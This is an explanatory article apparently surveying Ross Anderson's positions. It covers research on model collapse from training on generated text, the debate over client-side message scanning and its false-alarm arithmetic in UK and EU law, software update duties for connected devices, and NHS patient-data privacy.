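Anderson described the findings more dramatically on his group's blog, writing that "within a few generations, text becomes garbage". The jackrabbit example fits that description, but average perplexity rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a critique of research on model collapse. The preprint reported only early signs of collapse in fine-tuned language models. Anderson's sentence also combined the text results with the Gaussian ones, where complete collapse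 is certain only as the number of generations goes to infinity.

The team generated text with beam search, which probably made things worse too. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it tends to drop unusual phrasing before the next model can learn it.

The *Nature* version made a more careful claim. The preprint's abstract attributed irreversible defects to the "use of model-generated content in training", while the *Nature* abstract attributed them to its "indiscriminate use". The added word allows for the possibility that developers might avoid the defects by filtering generated data or mixing it with human text.

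### Keeping the original data

Most of the early experiments used replacement, in which each generation's output replaces the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that accumulation, in which new data is added to the old, is more realistic because old text stays online when new text appears. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The models' error rose with every generation under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation.

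They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Let $d$ be the number of input variables, $T$ the number of data points added per generation, and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the data. After $n$ generations the errors are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

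Under accumulation, the $i$-th batch makes up $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. Those terms sum to at most $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might explain the benefit by itself. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a case in which the dataset grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. The formulas give these errors, as multiples of the first model's (the middle column is approximate):

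| Generations | Replacement | Growing dataset, all generated | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

More data slows the damage, but the error still grows without limit unless the original data stay in the training set. The language models behaved the same way. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) found that the error can stay bounded even with purely generated data if the dataset grows faster than linearly across generations, for instance by doubling each time, though this soon becomes very expensive.

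Shumailov and his co-authors had tried accumulation themselves in a Gaussian simulation in the preprint, and reported that the changes were "inevitable, although attenuated". The disagreement is therefore partly about how much damage counts. A bounded error can still level off 64 per cent above the first model's. Average error can also hide the loss of rare cases. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated generated pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the model stopped producing details such as glasses. Their language test was easy in this respect, because children's stories probably contain few rare facts to lose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written even the original stories.

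### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it. In one study, a standard measure of error in generated images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the study called this collapse because the images had got worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues judged from the same graph that collapse had been avoided, since the error had stopped growing.

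Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the popular claim that generated text will make future models useless is overstated. Earlier data remains available after a model is trained, and developers have been collecting more data and filtering it better. They also calculated that, in the simple sampling model, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. With the amount of text now available, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed any effect. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so the two critiques are not fully independent.

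The calculation gives much less reason to worry about total collapse than about losing the tails. According to Suresh and colleagues, the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data. Under pure replacement, a word that occurs 1,000 times has a better than 99.99 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations, while a word that occurs once has about a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in the first. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some real tail data, though they can't say how much or how fast, and they warn that the harm may fall disproportionately on minority groups. Shumailov and colleagues had raised the same concern about marginalised groups.

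Other researchers defend a stronger version of the original warning. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues analysed a regression problem in which part of the training data is generated. They found that a share as small as 1 per cent can stop larger training sets from improving the model. Larger models could make the effect worse, although very large ones might reduce it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) used a simple statistical model and likewise concluded that developers who mix real and generated data have to choose the amount of the latter carefully.

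These results are compatible with Gerstgrasser's. If a fixed share of the data is slightly wrong, collecting more of the same mixture doesn't correct the error, so progress stops even though the model doesn't collapse. That would be a serious loss for a company that spends heavily on larger datasets. But the result depends on how wrong the generated data are, and developers can check and filter them.

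### Evidence from 2026

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, studied a network of models that learn from one another rather than a single model that learns from itself. This is closer to the real web, which contains the output of many companies' models. They proved, for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, that the error stays under control if every model has a path to reliable data, either directly or through other models. A model with reliable data of its own can still collapse if it also learns from a model that has no such path, so a developer's risk of collapse depends partly on how other developers train their models.

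Theorists now largely agree that replacing all real data with generated data leads to collapse, and that enough real data prevents the worst of it. *Context Collapse* (2026) accepts that careful accumulation of data avoids catastrophe but argues that generated data can limit the benefits of scale. But stronger claims still circulate. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, repeat that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse and that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible.

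Developers have started to use generated data on purpose, with good results. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens of generated text. The team, from the AI company Pleias and several universities, began with about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. They had models write questions about each passage, then answers and reasoning based on the passage and a related one. They trained a 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH and two identical models on ordinary data, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs from the web. They also gave the two comparison models some extra training in answering questions. The SYNTH model beat them by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones.

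SYNTH shows that generated text can be better training material than the human text it came from, but it doesn't show that repeatedly training models on generated text is safe. Every question is based on a Wikipedia passage that people wrote, so the original facts are present throughout. The models that generated SYNTH had also learned from large amounts of ordinary data, which brought in more human text. And the team trained only one generation. To test collapse, they would have to let the new model write the next dataset without the Wikipedia passages, train another model on it, and repeat.

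The team saw this loss of variety when they prompted a single large model with rotating instructions and its questions converged on a narrow range of phrasings. They had to train a separate question-writing model and randomly vary the type, style and complexity of its questions. A larger SYNTH model, with 13 billion parameters, also contained little information about subjects outside the original articles. It declined to answer on about 67 per cent of them, and the precision of the answers it did give fell from 82 to 62 per cent. A comparable web-trained model declined on only 7 per cent and kept a precision of 81 per cent.

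### The value of human data

Anderson compared generated text to pollution. He wrote that people had filled the oceans with plastic and the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, and were now about to fill the internet "with blah". He expected this to help firms that had already scraped the web, or that controlled access to people's interactions at scale. The *Nature* paper also predicts a "first mover advantage" and argues that data from genuine human interactions will become more valuable.

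Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 per cent of a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT, the share was 35 per cent. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, so Pew warns that the second figure describes dated pages, not the whole web.

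Other counts are higher. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used several detectors on more than 5 million pages and estimated that nearly 25 per cent contained generated text by August 2026. Graphite, a marketing agency, found that about half of new articles were written mainly by models, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*. That share has been roughly level since early 2025. The studies sampled different kinds of page and used different criteria to separate human from AI writing, so their figures are hard to compare directly.

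These measurements look much more like accumulation than replacement, since most text on the web is still written by people. Generated text is also unevenly spread. Pew found it on about 10 per cent of .com pages but only about 1 per cent of .edu and .gov pages, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found the least of it on the pages most central to the web's network of links. A developer can therefore avoid much of it by choosing sources carefully. Google did something similar, according to the *Nature* paper, when it gave more weight to trustworthy sites after content farms filled the web with cheaply produced articles.

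Filtering gets harder when nobody knows where a text came from. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated. Shumailov and colleagues had suggested that AI companies share information about the origin of content. The companies have some reason to do so, because their models' output ends up on the web they train on. But a company that labels its output also helps its competitors, and the many people who publish generated text are almost unaffected by the harm it does to future models.

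Early collectors' advantage looks weaker than Anderson expected, at least for old public text. Common Crawl, the public web archive that Pew sampled, goes back to 2008, so a newcomer can still get pages from before ChatGPT. SYNTH also suggests that developers can get more out of a small amount of good human text, which makes that text more valuable but means they need less of it.

Old archives contain nothing about recent events, and more than a third of the dated pages published since ChatGPT show signs of AI authorship. Text is also getting harder to obtain. *It's All Training* reports that some site owners now block AI companies from collecting their pages, and that copyright concerns have led to removals from public datasets. This favours firms that collected the material earlier, as Anderson predicted, but it results from a dispute over scraping and copyright, so it isn't evidence that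 model collapse has raised the value of human writing.

Anderson's point about human interactions holds up better. About half of American adults now use chatbots, according to Pew, and public datasets contain only a small fraction of their conversations. The companies that run popular chatbots receive new human writing every day that a newcomer can't scrape. This writing may be worth more to them than an old copy of the web.

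## Message scanning, device safety and patient data

Police forces and intelligence agencies, like AI companies, want access to private conversations. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so a service such as WhatsApp cannot check messages on its servers. Client-side scanning gets around this by using software on the user's phone to check messages and photos before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted. The software can report anything suspicious to the company or the authorities.

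### Scanning on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced a system of this kind for iPhone photos. It relied on perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The phone would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with a list of known abuse images, and Apple's staff could look at the matches only once an account had about 30. After heavy criticism Apple delayed the launch and quietly shelved the plan in 2022, as Martin reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026).

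That October, Anderson and thirteen other security researchers argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021) that client-side scanning creates serious risks for everyone and is of doubtful help to the police. A phone's owner already has to trust the companies that make the phone and its software. With a scanner, the owner must also trust whoever chooses the forbidden images or trains the model that looks for them. Insiders and outsiders can manipulate images so that the scanner misses illegal pictures or flags innocent ones. Because the scanner is on every phone, attackers have a copy to test their attacks on.

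The researchers also expected governments to widen the search. In the Light Blue Touchpaper blog post *Bugs in our pockets?*, Anderson imagined requests to look for missing children, then for photos of the Dalai Lama, then for anything copyright lawyers objected to. Apple had said it would refuse such requests, but a company can't promise to disobey the law. The group concluded that Apple's design was probably about the best anyone could do, but that a rational person still shouldn't trust it. The safeguards needed to prevent abuse would also make scanning a weak tool for the police.

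A British programme later provided a small test of this argument. The Home Office and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, paid for five prototypes, which a research project called REPHRAIN evaluated. Anderson writes in *Bugs still considered harmful* that one prototype looked for known abuse images, another combined image scanning with a profanity filter, and three detected nudity. Only the first team had real abuse images for training or testing, and its design had poor controls against wider use and malicious accusations. Anderson judged that none of the five came close to acceptable privacy and effectiveness. This supports his view that the problem is hard, but five early prototypes can't show that nobody will solve it.

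### The case for scanning

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two technical directors at GCHQ, argued for scanning in July 2022 in "Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms". They denied that society had to choose between safe spaces for abusers and insecurity for everyone, and saw no reason why client-side scanning could not work safely in many situations. They divided online child sexual abuse into seven kinds, including grooming, live streaming and the exchange of images between offenders. For grooming, they suggested a language model on the phone that could prompt the user to report a conversation to a moderator.

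Scanning on companies' servers finds offenders. In the year that Levy and Robinson describe, NCMEC, the American clearing house for abuse reports, received 29.4 million reports and sent 102,842 of them to Britain's National Crime Agency. These led the police to arrest or interview more than 6,500 suspects, and the authorities "safeguarded" more than 8,500 children.

In *Chat Control or Child Protection?*, Anderson (2022) estimated that the reports led to only about 750 prosecutions, less than 3 per cent of the 27,233 prosecutions for indecent-image offences in 2019. The estimate is rough, because he seems to have applied the 12 per cent charge rate for all child sexual abuse investigations, and cases that start with an illegal image may be easier to prosecute. He complained that "safeguarded" could mean anything from taking a child into care to cautioning a parent, but accepted that scanning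 sometimes catches a man who is abusing his stepchild.

Anderson doubted that more surveillance would help much. For about two years, until 2010, German police had bulk records linking internet addresses to people. A Max Planck Institute study found that the records had not deterred crime, helped to solve it or increased convictions. The comparison with message scanning is indirect, because the records did not contain messages or images.

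### The false-alarm calculation

Anderson's main technical objection to message scanning was that grooming is hard to detect from text alone. Software can recognise a copy of a known image fairly reliably, but a groomer's messages may look like anyone else's. Anderson's group had collected more than 148 million messages from cybercrime and extremist forums, and struggled to get error rates much below 5 to 10 per cent using only text. Spam filters do better because they also use information about the sender and the pattern of messages.

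People in the EU send and receive about 10 billion messages a day. If a filter wrongly flags 10 per cent of them, it raises a billion false alarms, or 625 a day for each of Europe's 1.6 million police officers. Anderson thought that an effective filter would need a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent, which would still produce 100,000 false alarms a day. The UK's National Crime Agency uses 200 staff to sort about 100,000 alerts a year. At the same pace, Europe would need about 73,000 people to sort the false alarms alone.

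The multiplication is correct, but it matters which error rate the 10 per cent measures. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent messages that a filter flags, while precision is the share of flagged messages that are illegal. In a July 2022 post, Anderson wrote that his group had once expected to detect hate speech with 92 per cent precision, "which would mean a false-alarm rate of 8%", and predicted perhaps a billion false alarms a day. But 92 per cent precision only means that 8 of every 100 alarms are false. The number of alarms also depends on how common hate speech is and how much of it the filter catches.

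The two measures can agree in a test. Suppose that half the test messages are hateful, and that the filter flags 92 per cent of those and 8 per cent of the innocent ones. Its precision is then 92 per cent and its false-positive rate is 8 per cent. On real traffic, where illegal messages are rare, the same filter would have a far lower precision. If there are $N$ messages, of which $n$ are illegal, and the filter catches all the illegal ones and has a false-positive rate of $f$, then

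$$\text{precision} = \frac{n}{n + f(N-n)}$$

With 10 billion messages a day, a million of them illegal, the results are approximately:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 billion | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 million | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 50% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 91% |

Anderson accused the European Commission of miscalculating the number of false alarms. He said an internal paper assumed 10 per cent false positives and applied the figure to a million true positives, when it should have applied it to all 10 billion messages. But the Commission probably meant that 10 per cent of alarms would be false. Its 2022 impact assessment called Microsoft's grooming detector 88 per cent accurate, and explained that human reviewers would clear 12 of every 100 flagged conversations. If the internal paper used its figure in the same way, its arithmetic was about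 right, and Anderson had treated the share of alarms that are false as the share of all messages wrongly flagged.

The Commission's assumption is still very optimistic. The filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001 per cent for only a tenth of its alarms to be false. That is thousands of times lower than the error rates Anderson's group had found. If fewer than a million messages a day are illegal, the rate would have to be even lower.

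A billion alarms is closer to a worst case than a forecast. An operator can raise the threshold for an alarm and accept that the filter will miss more. Grooming detectors can also judge whole conversations, of which there are far fewer, instead of single messages. In one study that Levy and Robinson cited, it took an average of between 26 and 161 messages to raise an alarm. The researchers had no real grooming conversations to train on, so they used sexual chats between adults and chats in which adults pretended to be children. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work on real children's messages.

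False alarms also do harm that the totals don't capture. A father photographed his toddler's swollen genitals at a nurse's request, and his phone uploaded the picture automatically. Google classified it as abuse and suspended his accounts. The police cleared him, but he could not get the accounts back. Levy and Robinson expected human moderators to correct such mistakes. Anderson replied that neither the agencies nor the companies suffer much when they accuse an innocent person. But a company that ignores an alarm might be sued, so blocking the account is cheaper and safer than paying someone to investigate. He had explained British banks' behaviour in much the same way.

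### Reports from users and local policing

Anderson wanted platforms to respond properly when people report abuse. According to survey evidence he cited, about half the victims of serious sextortion, or blackmail with intimate images, try to report it to the platform. But moderators cost money, so companies limit moderation. They pay attention to copyright lawyers and the police because ignoring them can be expensive, and Anderson proposed fines large enough to make companies take ordinary users as seriously.

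British law can also discourage a victim from reporting. A 16-year-old blackmailed over an intimate video she made of herself has to admit to an offence when she goes to the police, because making an indecent image of anyone under 18 is a crime whatever the intent. Anderson wanted Parliament to make intent part of the offence. Since most child abuse happens in families, he also wanted more money for local police and social workers, who can notice things that a central agency reading alerts would miss.

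User reports will miss some cases. Two offenders who exchange images have no reason to report each other. Anderson cites a Canadian survey of 150 people whose abuse had appeared online, in which 87 per cent were under 12 when the abuse began. A young child abused by a relative is unlikely to contact a platform, although a social worker might notice.

Child-protection campaigners pressed Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, for scanning on devices because they feared that abusers were using encrypted services to avoid detection. According to Martin, supporters say no other method can find abuse images sent over those services. Anderson's calculation doesn't refute this argument, because it is about text, and matching known images is much more accurate. The objection in *Bugs in our Pockets*, that users cannot check or control what the scanner looks for, does apply to known images.

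### Where the British and EU laws stand

The UK's Online Safety Bill proposed to let Ofcom make services scan messages with "accredited technology". In October 2022 Anderson called for Parliament to scrap this power. He argued that false alarms would swamp the police, that bulk interception had always been illegal in Britain, and that the power would breach the European Convention on Human Rights. But he supported the bill's plan to make platforms deal with users' reports. The bill became law in 2023 with the scanning power in section 121.

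The power is narrower than Anderson feared in one respect. According to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), it covers child sexual abuse content even in private messages, but terrorism content only where people share it publicly. Ofcom can make an order only if it considers it necessary and proportionate.

The government published accuracy standards for scanning tools on 4 September 2026, according to the official notice *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). In Ofcom's May draft, developers submit evidence about their tool, and an assessor scores each answer 5, 1 or 0. A tool needs at least 80 out of 100 for its performance evidence and 60 overall. Developers must evaluate the false-positive rate, defined as in the calculation above, but the draft sets no upper limit on it. Ofcom also rejected mandatory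 independent tests, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The draft scheme is a little like the Common Criteria scheme that Anderson distrusted, because the developer still supplies most of the evidence, although it no longer picks the assessor.

Ofcom announced tougher rules on abuse material in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) on 16 November. Large platforms will have to look for previously unseen abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly. The rules start in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Martin reports that Ofcom said it has no power under the Act to regulate devices.

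Section 121 of the Online Safety Act remains in place. Ofcom had not announced any accredited scanning tool by mid-November, so it had none to impose, though the law also lets it order a company to try to develop one. Ofcom said it had high confidence only in tools that detect abuse images, and it dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically. That is consistent with Anderson's doubts about scanning text.

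The European Commission's original 2022 proposal included client-side scanning of encrypted messages. The European Parliament rejected this, and the member states did too after years of negotiation, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). Parliament and the member states now disagree mainly about voluntary scanning. A temporary exception to EU privacy rules let companies scan private chats until it lapsed in April 2026 (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *EU einig bei «Chatkontrolle»*, 2026). In July the EU restored the exception until 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

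The member states and the Commission want to make the exception permanent. Parliament instead wants compulsory searches that are limited to particular suspects and known material and require a judge's permission. A round of talks at the end of September failed to settle the matter, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026).

Ireland, which is chairing the talks for the member states, hoped to finish on 8 December. Reuter reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) that important points were still open on 2 December. Ireland had also proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could still let companies choose to use client-side scanning.

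### Software updates for cars and medical devices

Anderson mainly addressed AI regulation through particular cases, rather than by proposing a general AI law or warning about catastrophic risk. When he called using AI to replace police officers, social workers and teachers "magical thinking" in *Chat Control or Child Protection?*, he was criticising a specific policy. He was similarly practical about the safety of devices that contain software.

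In 2017 Éireann Leverett, Richard Clayton and Anderson published a study of cars, medical devices and electrical equipment such as smart meters. It grew out of work for the European Commission. Regulators had usually tested these products before sale and then largely left them alone. That works badly once a product is online, because an attacker may find a flaw years later and use it against every unit at once. The researchers argued that safety regulators needed their own security engineers, and that manufacturers should have to fix flaws throughout a product's life, which for a car may be twenty years. Phone makers often stopped sending updates after only a few years.

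The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, turns much of this into law. Manufacturers must handle security flaws for as long as they expect people to use a product, normally at least five years. They set this period themselves, within limits, and have a financial reason to keep it short. Under the Act's timetable, the duty to report flaws under active attack started in September 2026, and most other duties start in December 2027. The Act excludes cars and medical devices, which have their own safety rules, so the regulators of those products still need the expertise that the study recommended.

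### Patient data

Anderson had worked on medical privacy since the 1990s, when he wrote a security policy for the British Medical Association. It required clinicians to tell patients which people could open their records and, except in emergencies and a few cases set by law, to get the patients' consent. He also argued that deleting names does not make detailed records anonymous. Someone who knows the dates of two of a patient's hospital visits might be able to pick out that patient's record and read everything else in it.

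The Royal Free hospital trust in London fell well short of that standard of consent. It gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that warns doctors about acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the law, partly because it had not told patients enough about this use. The trust had to sign an undertaking to improve but paid no fine. Streams applied a standard NHS formula and did not use AI at the time, so the case was mainly about an AI company's access to patient data.

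Since 2018 patients in England have been able to opt out of the use of their confidential records for research and planning. The opt-out does not cover their own care or records that the NHS considers anonymous, even if someone could still work out whose they are, so the problem Anderson raised earlier remains. The NHS has also continued to bring in outside technology companies. In 2023 NHS England chose a group led by Palantir, an American software company, to supply a platform that connects data across hospitals.
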